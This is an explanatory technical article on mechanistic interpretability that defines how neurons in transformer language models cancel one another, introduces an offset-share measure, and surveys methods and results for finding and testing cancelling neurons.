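# Neurons that cancel one another in transformer language models: how to find them and test what they do

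## What it means for one neuron to cancel another

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes text split into tokens (words or parts of words) and scores every possible next token. Systems such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the parts inside such a network to try to explain how it produces its scores. Neurons are among the smallest of those parts, and a common way to find out what a neuron does is to delete it and see how the scores change.

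That method can mislead if a second neuron counteracts the first. One neuron might greatly raise a word's score while another lowers it almost as much, leaving little net effect on the output. Deleting the first neuron might also make the second less active, in which case the scores would barely change even though the first neuron was contributing substantially. Testing whether this happens in a given model requires a definition of cancellation, which starts from how a transformer adds up the outputs of its components.

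### What a neuron adds

At every token position the model holds a vector: a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that researchers still use a great deal, and of 4,096 in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The model is a stack of layers, and each layer has two blocks. An attention block moves information from one position to another, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each reads it and adds an output to it, so the vector after the last layer is a plain sum, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out:

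final vector = token embedding + all attention outputs + all MLP outputs

A transformer starts from the token embedding, a vector to which each layer adds its output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a channel through which the layers communicate. Whatever one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer adds the negative of it. The stream is crowded, since halfway through a 50-layer model the layers so far contain about 100 neurons for each of its dimensions. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons free up room by reading what an earlier component wrote and writing the opposite, which is one reason to expect cancellation.

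An MLP's output is itself a sum, with one term for each neuron:

MLP output = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₘwₘ

Here aᵢ is the neuron's activation, a number that changes with the input, and wᵢ is its write vector, which stays fixed after training. The product aᵢwᵢ is the neuron's contribution for one token in one context. Some models also add a constant vector that belongs to no neuron. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) splits MLPs this way in a model built like GPT-2 small, with 3,072 neurons in each of its twelve layers.

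The activation can come about in two ways. In a plain MLP,

aᵢ = φ(rᵢ · z)

where z is the residual stream after a rescaling step called normalisation, rᵢ holds the neuron's read weights, and φ is a fixed function. If φ is ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero, the neuron can only ever push one way along its write vector. GELU, the function in GPT-2, is similar but dips slightly below zero, to about −0.17 at its lowest. Llama, Gemma and many other recent models use a gated MLP instead, in which each neuron has a second set of read weights gᵢ:

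aᵢ = Swish(gᵢ · z) × (rᵢ · z)

Swish, also known as SiLU, is another smooth relative of ReLU. When the first factor is large, the gate is open and the second factor sets the sign. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that the same neuron can therefore add its write vector in one context and subtract it in another. In the gated models that Oskin examined, nearly half of the components carrying a prediction had negative activations. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) likewise found that the negative side of GELU and SiLU plays an active role, although many analyses of neurons had looked mainly at large positive activations. Closed gates also let through small negative values, whose combined effect matters across thousands of neurons.

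Whether two neurons cancel therefore depends on their contributions, not on their write vectors alone. When their activations have opposite signs, two neurons reinforce each other if their write vectors are opposite and cancel if their write vectors are the same. Gerstner and Schütze note that flipping the signs of both rᵢ and wᵢ leaves a gated neuron's behaviour unchanged, so the direction of its write vector is partly a matter of convention.

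### From contributions to scores

After the last layer the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by a matrix, the unembedding, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The results are the scores, called logits. A neuron's direct effect on one token's logit is

direct effect = a × (w · u) / s

where u is that token's row, adjusted for fixed weights in the normalisation, and s is the size of the final stream, which the normalisation divides out. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, use the fact that for a given input, with s held fixed, a logit is a sum of such terms plus a constant. The catch is that s depends on everything in the stream. Take one contribution away and s changes, and every logit changes a little with it. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, define a neuron's direct effect before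 the final normalisation, leaving s out. For comparing two neurons at the same position in an unmodified run that makes no difference, since both effects have the same divisor.

The direct effect leaves out whatever a neuron does through later components. To include it, researchers overwrite the neuron's activation and let the model recompute everything downstream. The resulting change in the output is the total effect. Ablation overwrites the activation with something meant to remove its information, such as zero, the neuron's average, or its value on an unrelated input (resample ablation). *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) used resample ablation on whole attention layers, with replacement values from 15 other prompts. Activation patching is the same operation with a replacement chosen to test something specific. For instance, the replacement might be the neuron's value on the same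 sentence with one fact changed.

### The offset share

Take a target neuron and a second neuron, active at the same token position, and let A and B stand for their contributions. The offset share of B on A is

offset share = −(A · B) / (A · A)

The numerator is the negative of the inner product of the two contributions, and the denominator is the squared length of A. The ratio is the fraction of A that B removes, measured along A's direction. A value of 1 means B removes all of A in that direction, and a value above 1 means B more than cancels A there. A value of 0 means the two contributions are at right angles, and a negative value means B adds to A.

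Suppose the stream had only two dimensions, with A = (2, 1) and B = (−1.5, 0.6). The inner product is −3 + 0.6 = −2.4 and the squared length of A is 4 + 1 = 5, so the offset share is 0.48. By this measure, B cancels about half of A, but the effect differs between coordinates. The two contributions add up to (0.5, 1.6), so B removes three quarters of what A wrote to the first coordinate and raises the second from 1 to 1.6. A later neuron that reads only the second coordinate receives a larger signal because of B.

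The fraction of A that B offsets depends on the direction u that a later component or a logit reads, and equals −(B · u) / (A · u). It is 0.75 for the first coordinate, −0.6 for the second, and 0.3 for the direction (1, 1), which reads both equally. The earlier figure of 0.48 comes from taking u along A itself, a reasonable default when nobody yet knows what reads the target. If the question is about a particular answer, the direction of that answer's logit is a better choice. When A writes very little along u, the ratio can be very large and mean little, so it is best reported with A · u and B · u.

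"Coordinate" here stands for a direction that some part of the model reads. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the whole residual stream, and the weights with it, wouldn't change what the model does. The rotation would change the individual coordinates but preserve inner products, so the offset share doesn't depend on the choice of axes.

The offset share depends on which neuron is the target. When B is the target, the denominator is the squared length of B, which is 2.61, and the share rises to 0.92, so A removes nearly all of B even though B removes only about half of A. Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two vectors, so it is −0.66 whichever neuron is the target. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses cosine similarity to compare whole layers. It works well there for spotting a pattern, but a tiny contribution can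 have a cosine of −1 with the target and remove almost none of it. *Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) measures how far one layer writes along the previous layer's contribution, in units of that contribution's length. This is the offset share with the sign reversed, applied to layers. The offset share has the further advantage of being additive, so the offset from ten neurons together is the sum of their ten shares.

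### Three ways to wire a cancelling pair

The offset share describes two vectors in one run of the model. At least three arrangements of the network can produce the same number, so it does not indicate why the vectors oppose each other.

When both neurons are in the same layer, they compute in parallel from the same input, so neither can respond to the other's output. Any opposition between them comes from how their weights process that shared input. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) gives an exact example for neural networks in general, adding two neurons with identical read weights and opposite write vectors. Their activations are always equal, so their contributions sum to zero on every input, and the network computes the same function as before. Pairs in a trained model may cancel much less exactly. Which components run in parallel also depends on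 the architecture. In most transformers, the MLP reads the residual stream after the attention block has written to it. In the Pythia models, which interpretability researchers often use, both blocks of a layer read the same input, so an MLP neuron cannot respond to an attention head in its own layer.

The second neuron can instead be in a later layer and read what the target wrote. Its read weights have a substantial inner product with the target's write vector, so its activation depends on how strongly the target fired, and its output opposes the target's. Rushing and Nanda use the word "erasure" only for cases with this causal link. Janiak and colleagues, in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found attention heads in a four-layer transformer that consistently remove what earlier heads wrote. Neurons can do the same, but a neuron's activation depends on the signal along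 the direction it reads, regardless of which components wrote it. If three earlier components write along that direction, the neuron opposes all three. Dam and Gopalakrishnan find that much of the opposition between neighbouring layers is indiscriminate in this way, so a later neuron that reads and opposes the target may have no particular connection with it.

The two neurons may instead share an upstream cause. Suppose an attention head copies a person's name into the residual stream. The target neuron reads the head's output and raises that name's logit. Some layers later, a second neuron reads the same output and lowers the logit. The second neuron always opposes the target, but it would do the same if the target weren't there. Rushing and Nanda say that this would not be erasure. Observation alone can't show whether the later neuron reads the target or the head, because the two contributions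 rise and fall together over thousands of prompts in either case. Intervening on the target can separate the two accounts, since only a neuron that depends on the target's write should respond. In real pairs, the later neuron may also read some of both.

### Compensation and redundancy

All three arrangements are cases of cancellation because both opposing contributions are present in an ordinary run, without any intervention. Patrawala and colleagues measured something similar for whole layers by running unmodified models on about 100,000 tokens of text and comparing what each layer wrote. In five of seven model families, neighbouring layers wrote partly against each other, with an average cosine of about −0.2. Each layer's contribution is a sum over thousands of neurons and several attention heads, so these results don't identify any cancelling pair, but they do show that opposition is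 part of normal operation.

Compensation, or self-repair, is a change that follows an intervention. Rushing and Nanda measure it as the change in a logit minus the change in the deleted component's own direct effect. If a component adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and deleting it lowers that logit by only 0.2, then something else has made up for the other 0.3.

Cancellation can produce measured self-repair, so the two are easy to confuse. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, one component adds x to a logit, and a later component reads the first one's output and adds −0.7x, for a net effect of 0.3x. Deleting the first component also stops the second from contributing, so the logit drops by only 0.3x. The measured self-repair is then 0.7x, although no component has taken over the first one's role. Ahmad and colleagues argue that compensation in general is opposition of this kind, which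 is already present before the deletion and stops because of it. But compensation can have other causes. A component that was inactive in the ordinary run could become active once the target is deleted, and the final normalisation can restore part of a logit because s, the scale it divides by, has shrunk.

Cancellation also differs from redundancy, in which two neurons do the same job. In the simplest case, one is a copy of the other, with the output weights divided between them. Their contributions point the same way, so the offset share is negative (exactly −1 if the contributions are equal). Deleting one removes its share of the logit, but the model may still pick the same token because the other's share is enough. A silent backup has an offset share of 0 until something activates it. All three kinds of neuron can explain why an answer survives the loss of another neuron, but in the unmodified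 run the offset share is positive for a canceller, negative for a duplicate and zero for a backup.

The terms in the literature don't match these distinctions neatly. "Canceller" is the broad term here for any component whose contribution offsets part of the target's, either along the target's write vector or on a chosen output, however the two are connected. An erasure neuron must also depend causally on the component it opposes. A suppression neuron, as Gerstner and Schütze describe the term, has output weights that push down a specific set of tokens. This definition doesn't require a second neuron, so a neuron that suppresses the names of months doesn't cancel any of the contribution of a target that never promotes them. Gerstner and Schütze's own term, "depletion neuron", refers to a neuron that detects a direction and removes it from the residual stream, judged by its weights alone.

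Ahmad and colleagues call a component a "counterweight" if its support for the answer rises as the target's signal weakens. Most of their featured examples oppose the answer in the ordinary run, but the definition doesn't require this. Suppose a component would support the answer with a strength of 1.0 without the target's signal, and the signal reduces that to 0.6. The component is a counterweight, but it cancels nothing on that output because it still supports the answer.

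## Measuring how much neurons cancel

The offset share compares two contributions at a time, and GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons, so there are many pairs to check. Before searching for particular pairs, it helps to measure how much opposition there is in total. For a single logit, this means comparing the sum of all the contributions that raised it with the sum of all those that lowered it.

### Gross and net mass

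With the final stream's size s held fixed, a token's logit is an exact sum:

logit = part from the embeddings and any constants + κ₁ + κ₂ + … + κₙ

Each κᵢ is the direct effect of one component. Oskin, who uses this split, counts both MLP neurons and attention channels as components. A channel is one of the numbers inside an attention head (64 per head in GPT-2 small). Like a neuron's activation, it multiplies a fixed write vector. A model built like GPT-2 small has 46,080 components.

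Call the sum of the positive effects P and the total size of the negative effects Q. Then

net mass N = P − Q

gross mass G = P + Q

The ratio Q / N is the opposing mass per unit of net effect. When the net is positive, G / N equals 2Q / N + 1, so either ratio determines the other.

Suppose five neurons have direct effects of +3.0, +1.2, +0.8, −2.4 and −1.6 on a token's logit. The positive effects sum to P = 5.0, and the magnitudes of the negative effects sum to Q = 4.0. The net mass is P − Q = 1.0, the gross mass is P + Q = 9.0, and the opposing mass of 4.0 is four times the net mass.

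Researchers often describe how concentrated a prediction is by counting how many components, added from largest to smallest, it takes to reach 90% of the total. The count depends heavily on which total they use. The first neuron is enough to pass 90% of the net total, because its effect of 3.0 is three times that total. It takes three neurons to reach 90% of the positive mass and four to reach 90% of the gross mass, which ignores signs.

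The count by net is so low here partly because the two negative neurons cut the net score from 5.0 to 1.0. If they contributed nothing, the count would rise to three. So a low count by net doesn't mean that the remaining neurons, which include these two, are unimportant.

These totals don't identify pairs either. On this logit, the −2.4 neuron offsets 80% of the first neuron's effect and 200% of the second's, and the totals give no reason to pair it with one rather than the other.

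### How much opposition a prediction contains

Oskin measured this in eighteen models. Six were new and differed mainly in their activation function. The other twelve had been released by other groups and ranged from GPT-2 small to models with seven billion parameters. The ratio of opposing mass to net had a median of seven across all eighteen models. It was twenty in the baseline, the GPT-2-style model used for most of the paper's results.

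The paper's abstract uses different wording, comparing the opposing mass with "the mass carrying" the predicted token. This phrase must mean the net mass, because the opposing mass can't exceed the supporting mass when the net is positive. A ratio of seven therefore means eight units of support and seven of opposition for each unit of net support.

The choice of total changes the component counts by a factor of a hundred or more:

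| Model | Activation function | Components for 90% of net | Components for 90% of gross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | GELU | 53 | 23,971 |
| Baseline design with ReLU | ReLU | 32 | 3,133 |
| GPT-2 small | GELU | 81 | 21,390 |
| OPT 125M (Meta) | ReLU | 31 | 3,291 |
| Gemma-3 1B (Google) | GELU, gated | 208 | 66,695 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (Alibaba) | SiLU, gated | 191 | 210,394 |
| Mistral 7B | SiLU, gated | 330 | 194,783 |

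These medians cover only predictions to which the model gave a probability of at least 0.3. Less confident predictions use more components. The net count depends little on the 90% threshold. In the five models where Oskin tried 99% instead, the count rose by at most a quarter.

The two ReLU models cancel far less than the others. ReLU outputs zero when a neuron's input is negative, whereas GELU outputs a small negative number. In the baseline, which uses GELU, about 60% of neuron inputs fall below −0.75, so most neurons are weakly subtracting their write vectors at any moment. This difference between ReLU and GELU probably explains much of the gap. Versions of the model with sigmoid or softplus neurons, whose outputs are never exactly zero, cancel about as much as the baseline.

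Tens of thousands of unrelated contributions would cancel heavily by chance, so a high ratio doesn't require any neuron to have learned to oppose another. If 46,080 contributions had equal sizes and random signs, the gross mass would typically be about √46,080, or 215, times the net. The baseline's gross mass is 41 times its net. This comparison is rough because real contributions vary greatly in size, which lowers the ratio expected from chance.

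### Is the opposing mass housekeeping?

Oskin thinks most of this mass has little effect on which token the model picks, and is a by-product of moving information between layers and keeping a crowded residual stream usable. Part of the evidence is how few components a prediction needs. The test keeps a small set of components at the position where the model makes its prediction and sets every other neuron and attention channel there to zero. The kept components recompute their values from what remains, while the rest of the text is processed normally. The set is sufficient if the model still picks the same token.

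The search for a set of components that is enough to produce the predicted token starts with components whose removal changes the prediction. If any of these have lost their inputs, the search adds the components that supply them. Once the set produces the token, the search removes every component that isn't needed. On the baseline, it succeeded for 115 of 150 predictions, with a median of eight components. Eight randomly chosen components never produced the token on any of the 115, and the eight with the largest direct effects did so on 7%. Oskin excluded the 12% of predictions where the token embedding alone was enough. Across the twelve released models, the median set size ranged from two to sixteen components.

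The random controls address the worry that almost anything might produce the right token once the competition is gone, but they don't show what the other 46,072 components do in an ordinary run. Zeroing those components removes opposition to the token along with support for it. In the five-neuron example, keeping only the first neuron would raise the token's score from 1.0 to 3.0. The token could still come first, which is all the test checks, but the model's confidence in it might be very different.

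A second version of the test partly answers this. Oskin fitted a fixed linear map that predicts each layer's output from its input, and replaced the zeros with its predictions. A similar search then needed a median of 18 components, compared with 16 when using zeros. So small sets also suffice when the background activity is fairly normal.

These sets aren't unique, though. When the search started from random components, it succeeded almost as often, and on a fifth of the predictions where both searches worked, the two sets shared no components. A neuron's absence from one set is therefore weak evidence that it plays no part in the prediction. In a related test, keeping more of a traced circuit sometimes preserved the prediction less often. Oskin attributes this to the unnatural state of a mostly empty model, but restoring components that oppose the answer could have the same effect.

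The better evidence for the housekeeping view comes from examining the opposing mass directly. For each of six models, Oskin collected a hundred pairs of positions that share their last four tokens but lead to different confident predictions. The token that won at one position is a plausible loser at the other. If the opposing mass served to suppress the loser in particular, the loser should face more opposition than other tokens do. On the baseline, the ratio of negative to positive mass was 0.96 for the loser, 0.97 for another of the model's top fifty candidates and 1.02 for a random token. Across the six models, the loser's net effect was still positive, at 63% to 84% of the winner's, and it lost because the winner had more support.

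Much of the opposition is also constant across positions. About three quarters of the mass on the baseline came from each component's average activation. The share was half in GPT-2 small and a quarter in both Gemma-3 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B.

The linear map provides a further argument. Oskin reports that it accounts for 74% of what a typical layer adds to the stream, measured by length. Measured by squared length, the usual basis for explained variance, the figure is about 55%, so a large share could still come from more specific computation.

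None of this rules out specific cancelling pairs. A neuron that consistently removes what an earlier neuron wrote would do so whichever token was about to win, so it would oppose losing and random tokens too. It would be both a housekeeping neuron and a canceller. A few dozen such pairs would barely change totals over tens of thousands of components, and direct logit accounting misses neurons that act only through later ones.

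### How grouping hides cancellation

Totals for whole layers hide even more cancellation. At a 2023 hackathon, researchers looked for the part of GPT-2 Large that makes it write "an" rather than "a". The model favoured "an" on a prompt about picking an apple, and "a" on a copy with "lemon" in place of "apple". The researchers then ran the lemon prompt while restoring activations from the apple prompt. Restoring a single neuron in layer 31 recovered 50% of the difference between the two prompts in the logit of "an" minus the logit of "a". Restoring the layer's entire MLP, including that neuron, recovered 49%.

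Neurons in the same layer don't affect one another's activations, so once the "an" neuron was restored, all the others together made almost no difference. That small total could come from thousands of negligible effects or from substantial positive and negative effects that cancel. The researchers also restored the neurons one at a time, and adding up the positive and negative effects separately would distinguish the two cases. This would still miss a neuron that opposed "an" equally on both prompts, because restoring it would change nothing. The missing percentage point isn't good evidence of opposition either, because it comes from one pair of prompts and later layers don't respond to changes in a strictly additive way.

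Merging components into groups can never increase the gross mass, and it lowers the gross mass whenever a group contains both signs. A measure that Shu (2026), in *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, applies to several kinds of network makes the effect of grouping easy to see. For contributions t₁ to tₙ,

R = (t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ)² / (t₁² + t₂² + … + tₙ²)

If the signs were random and independent, R would average 1. Values below 1 indicate cancellation, and values above 1 indicate reinforcement. For the five neurons above, R is 1 / 19.4, or about 0.05. If the +3.0 and −2.4 neurons are put in one group and the other three in a second, the group totals are 0.6 and 0.4, and R becomes 1 / 0.52, or about 1.9. The two groups seem to reinforce each other, even though the five neurons cancel almost completely.

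Shu found a milder version of this in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. The prompts gave each of two named entities an attribute, such as a colour, and asked about one of them. Shu nudged the output of an attention block along a direction related to whether the two attributes matched, then calculated how much each downstream route would change the answer, treating the nudge as small. The result is R for this direction minus R for random nudges of the same size. A negative value means that the routes' effects cancel more for this direction than for a random one.

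With four broad routes through the rest of the model, the difference was −0.0315 in Qwen and −0.0479 in Llama. Shu then split the last MLP into a group of neurons chosen on other prompts (about an eighth of the layer) and the remaining neurons, and the difference grew to −0.1068 in Qwen and −0.1706 in Llama. Only the grouping had changed, since the nudge and its total effect were the same in both calculations. The largest part of the increase came from the chosen neurons opposing the rest of their layer. Random groups of matched strength revealed almost none of it.

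Shu designed this split after seeing the weak result from the broad routes, but confirmed it on 256 new pairs of names. An intervention also supports it. Weakening the chosen neurons' response to an edit by 10% increased the edit's effect on the answer by about 0.00014 logits in Qwen and 0.00006 in Llama. These increases are tiny, but they are in the direction expected from cancellation. The result is for groups of over a thousand neurons and doesn't show which individual neurons oppose each other.

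A group of neurons can also cancel an edit's effect on one output while supporting it on another. In an image transformer, weakening one group increased the average effect of a background edit on one comparison between bird species and reduced it on another. Shu read both comparisons from the same run.

Finer divisions sometimes raise R. In an image classifier, R for edits to the background was 9.3 when Shu treated 512 channels separately, but 0.9 when Shu merged them into two groups by the sign of their weights for the predicted class. Channels within each group mostly reinforced one another, and this reinforcement outweighed the opposition between the groups. R is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researcher grouped the components. Component counts also depend on the grouping. On the baseline, counting whole attention heads instead of channels reduces Oskin's median from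 53 to 24.

### Cancellation among one neuron's own paths

Even a single neuron can be too coarse to measure, because it may affect the output by many routes. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) split a network's output into contributions from paths, where each path is a chain of neurons with one from every layer. To get a path's contribution, they multiply the derivatives along the chain and accumulate the product as the input changes from a blank baseline to the real image. These contributions add up exactly to the change in the output.

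Liu and colleagues trained a small network, with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, to recognise handwritten digits. One neuron in the first hidden layer was active on images of a 3 but added very little to the score for "3". There are 128 × 128 = 16,384 paths from this neuron to that score, and their positive and negative totals almost cancelled. These totals were similar in size to those for the "8" and "9" scores, on which the neuron had a large net effect. Adding up the paths through each later neuron hid much of the opposition, since most of those sums were dominated by one sign.

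Liu and colleagues chose the neuron because its activity and effect were poorly correlated, so we cannot use this example to estimate how common such neurons are. Although the network has no residual stream, the example shows that a neuron can be active and have almost no effect without a second neuron writing against it. In a transformer, what the target neuron writes could also reach the output by several routes that offset one another, and a search for opposing write vectors would then find nothing.

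## Finding a neuron's cancellers across contexts

Finding the neurons that offset a target neuron means scoring every other neuron against it in enough contexts to tell regular opposition from coincidence. The procedure below combines steps from several published searches, most of which had a different aim.

1. Collect token positions from many texts at which the target is clearly active. Neuron studies routinely gather positions like this, although usually for a task and not for a target.
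2. Decide what a canceller would have to offset, which could be the target's write vector or its effect on a named logit difference. Logit differences are standard in published work. Using the write vector follows from the definition of the offset share.
3. At each position, calculate how much every other neuron offsets the target, and keep the sign. Published methods give neurons signed scores against an answer or a layer's total output. Scoring them against one neuron is new here.
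4. Rank the neurons by their mean offset, and also by the share of contexts in which each reaches the top k (the top 20, for example). Published rankings often use means. The top-k share is an addition.
5. Fix the list and measure the same neurons again on new texts, including texts of other kinds. There is a published model for this step, but for attention heads.

### Choosing the contexts and the direction

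A neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) splits neurons' weight vectors into directions that each relate to a small set of words. Removing one such direction from a neuron's read weights changed its activation on some examples but not on others. A canceller might offset the target neuron for one of the things the target responds to and be inactive for the others, so the contexts need to cover all of them. Using only the texts that activate the target most strongly would probably miss some.

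A gated neuron can add its write vector in some contexts and subtract it in others, so it's best to search the two groups separately for its cancellers.

The number of token positions matters too. *RACE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ranked the neurons of Qwen3-4B by how consistently they contributed to their layer's output while the model wrote Python programs, then set the top 1% of MLP neurons in each layer to zero. When the ranking used every token the model generated, the model's score on the programming test fell from 82% to 3%. When the ranking used only the first token of each answer, the score fell to 70%. But neighbouring tokens in a text resemble each other, so ten texts with a hundred positions each give fewer than a thousand independent contexts. For the top-k share, it is safer to count texts than token positions.

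The choice of direction determines which cancellers the search can find. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a logit difference to find the neurons that make verbs agree with their subjects in Llama 3.1 8B. They scored each neuron on 300 pairs of phrases such as "The parents" and "The parent", where the difference is between the logits of "are" and "is". On 40 new pairs, about 200 neurons accounted for almost all of the model's preference between the verb forms.

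A neuron's score in that study is the difference in its activation between the two phrases, multiplied by an estimate of how strongly the activation affects the logit difference, including through later components. Like the test with the apple and lemon prompts, this score misses neurons that oppose the target equally on both phrases. Arora and colleagues also tried measuring each activation from zero instead of from its value on the other phrase, which is better suited to finding cancellation in an ordinary run.

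A compromise between the write vector and a logit difference would be one of the directions that Avrahamy and colleagues extract from the target's write vector. Using it would show whether a second neuron offsets the target's effect on one set of words but not its other effects.

### Scoring every neuron

Let a and b be the activations of the target and a candidate, and let w_A and w_B be their write vectors. The offset share then becomes

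offset share = −(b / a) × (w_A · w_B) / (w_A · w_A)

The last factor depends only on the weights, so a researcher can calculate it once for each of the other 36,863 neurons in GPT-2 small. Only the ratio b / a changes with the context. For a logit difference with direction u, the score is −(b / a) × (w_B · u) / (w_A · u). The calculation takes little computation. Wang and colleagues projected every neuron's contribution onto its layer's output, which added 0.63 times the computation of running the model. Two gradient-based methods added about 144 times.

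Because a is in the denominator, contexts in which the target is barely active can dominate the mean. If b stays the same and a falls from 2 to 0.1, the score becomes 20 times as large. A similar problem arises in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026, a different Wang), which divides each attention head's effect by the full change in the answer between two prompts. That study dropped pairs in which this change was 0.5 or less, leaving between 96 and 121 of the 200 pairs in each setting. Setting a minimum activation for the target serves the same purpose here.

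Many searches for important neurons discard the sign of a neuron's effect. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) criticises earlier methods for considering only the neurons that help with a task. The gradient-based rankings in the *RACE* comparison set negative scores to zero before averaging, so a neuron that always opposed the answer would score zero.

Ranking by absolute size keeps such neurons but mixes them with supporting ones. Wang ranked attention heads by the absolute effect of replacing their outputs with an average. On one family of tasks, the top-20 lists contained 9 of the 14 known cancellers and only 1 of the 27 supporting heads. On the other, they contained 1 of the 13 cancellers and 16 of the 27 supporting heads.

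A quick test can first narrow the search to a few layers. Over 300 runs, Janiak and colleagues tracked how much of one attention head's output remained at successive points in the residual stream. The same test works for a neuron. If the fraction remaining falls from 1.0 to 0.6 across one MLP, the neurons in that MLP together offset 40% of the target neuron's output. An MLP that leaves the fraction unchanged could still contain a canceller if other neurons in the layer offset its effect.

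### How the ranking depends on the statistic

Suppose the search scores three candidates in four contexts:

| Neuron | Context 1 | Context 2 | Context 3 | Context 4 | Mean offset | Contexts ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.40 | 0.02 | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.35 | 1 of 4 |
| Y | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 2 of 4 |
| Z | 0.60 | −0.50 | 0.55 | −0.45 | 0.05 | 1 of 4 |

X more than cancels the target in one context and does almost nothing in the others. Y removes about a quarter of the target every time. Z removes over half of it in two contexts and adds about half in the other two. Ranking by the mean puts X first, while ranking by the share of contexts in which a neuron reaches the top k, with k = 1, puts Y first. Averaging absolute values would put Z first, at 0.53.

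X is the neuron to investigate to find out why deleting the target did so little in context 1. Y is a better candidate for explaining why the target has a weak effect in general. Z looks unimportant if judged by its mean, but contexts 1 and 3 may share a feature that makes Z oppose the target, so that is worth checking before discarding Z.

*RACE* scores each neuron by a lower bound on its average contribution, which is the mean minus a margin for uncertainty. With the four contexts above, an ordinary 95% lower bound is 0.24 for Y and negative for X and Z, so Y ranks first. The margin shrinks as data accumulates. If the same four values recurred over 400 contexts, the bound would be about 0.30 for X and about 0.27 for Y, which puts X first again. The bound lowers scores that rest on too few contexts, but a few extreme contexts can still produce a high score.

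Dividing the mean by the standard deviation would rank X low regardless of the number of contexts, but it also raises the rank of neurons with tiny, steady effects. When Wang and colleagues selected MLP neurons this way on programming problems, deleting the five highest-ranked neurons in each layer did no damage specific to programming. The plain mean scored 2.79 on their index of specific damage, close to the full method's 2.91. The plain mean is therefore a reasonable default, and the top-k share can be used to check how widely the offset occurs.

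The top-k share should count a neuron only in contexts where its offset also exceeds a minimum, such as 0.05, because some neuron will rank first even when nothing offsets the target. If all 36,863 neurons were equally likely to reach the top 20, each would do so in about 0.05% of contexts. Neurons with large activations will exceed that share without being specific to the target, but 10% would still be very unusual. A canceller needn't appear in most contexts. Rushing and Nanda found that different neurons compensate for a deleted attention head on different prompts.

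Neurons can be ranked across the whole model or within each layer, depending on the question. Wang and colleagues ranked within layers because late neurons tend to score higher and would otherwise fill the list. For cancellation, a large late contribution does remove more of the target, so ranking across the model shows where most of the offset comes from. Ranking within layers is still useful for finding neurons that stand out from others at the same depth.

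### Checking the list on other kinds of text

With so many candidates, some will rank highly by chance, so Wang used separate prompts for each stage. Each prompt contained four pairs of numbers, labelled A or B according to a hidden rule, and a fifth pair for the model to label. Wang tested three Pythia models on two families of rules, which gave six combinations of model and family.

In each of the six combinations, Wang used 192 prompts to find 20 to 30 heads whose direct effects depended on the labels or were especially large. Wang then intervened on 200 pairs of prompts and kept 11 to 15 of these heads, each with an effect of at least 5% of the full change in the answer. Both stages corrected for the number of heads tested. The final lists contained 54 entries for heads that supported the correct answer and 27 for heads that opposed it. On 500 further prompts, the opposing heads as a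 group still opposed the correct answer in all six combinations.

The result was less stable when the task changed. In Pythia-410M, heads that opposed correct answers under one family of rules supported them when the task was to name antonyms. Deleting these heads lowered the correct antonym's logit by 1.56. On questions about capital cities, the same heads opposed the correct answer again. Neurons found by a search that used a logit difference could also switch between opposing and supporting the correct answer when the question changes. An offset along the target's write vector doesn't depend on which answer is correct, but it can still disappear or reverse when the activations change.

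In *RACE*, the effect of removing certain neurons didn't transfer between two sets of mathematics problems. As a comparison for their main method, Wang and colleagues selected the 5% of MLP neurons in each layer of OLMo-3.1-32B that most consistently wrote against their own layer's output on one set, MATH-500. Setting these neurons to zero raised accuracy on MATH-500 from about 86% to 97%, but accuracy on the other set, AMC, stayed at 80%. Testing only on MATH-500 would have suggested that these neurons lower the model's accuracy on mathematics in general.

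### What weights alone can show

A single matrix multiplication can find neurons with opposed write vectors without using any text, but the cosines need a baseline because some vectors will be opposed by chance. Cosines between random vectors in d dimensions have a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is about 0.036 for the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small. Among 3,072 random vectors, the one most opposed to a given target would have a cosine of about −0.12 or −0.13. Among 36,863, the number of other neurons in the model, it would be about −0.15. For the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, the standard deviation is 0.016.

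Many trained write vectors share a few common directions, so a better baseline than random vectors is how opposed the most opposed partner is for other neurons in the target's layer. This baseline helps to judge whether training aligned the target and its partner. Two neurons can still cancel when their cosine is within the range of chance, because the amount of cancellation also depends on their activations. For example, if the two write vectors are equally long, with a cosine of −0.12, and the second neuron is five times as active as the first, the offset share is 0.6.

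*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) reports a pair well beyond any such baseline. In a version of GPT-2 Medium, which has 1,024 dimensions, neuron 945 in layer 23 and neuron 2882 in layer 22 have write vectors with a cosine of −0.886, about 28 standard deviations from zero. A search based on a logit difference would probably miss this pair, because neuron 945 has less varied effects on the logits than any other neuron in the model. It mainly changes the size of the final stream, s, and with it the model's confidence.

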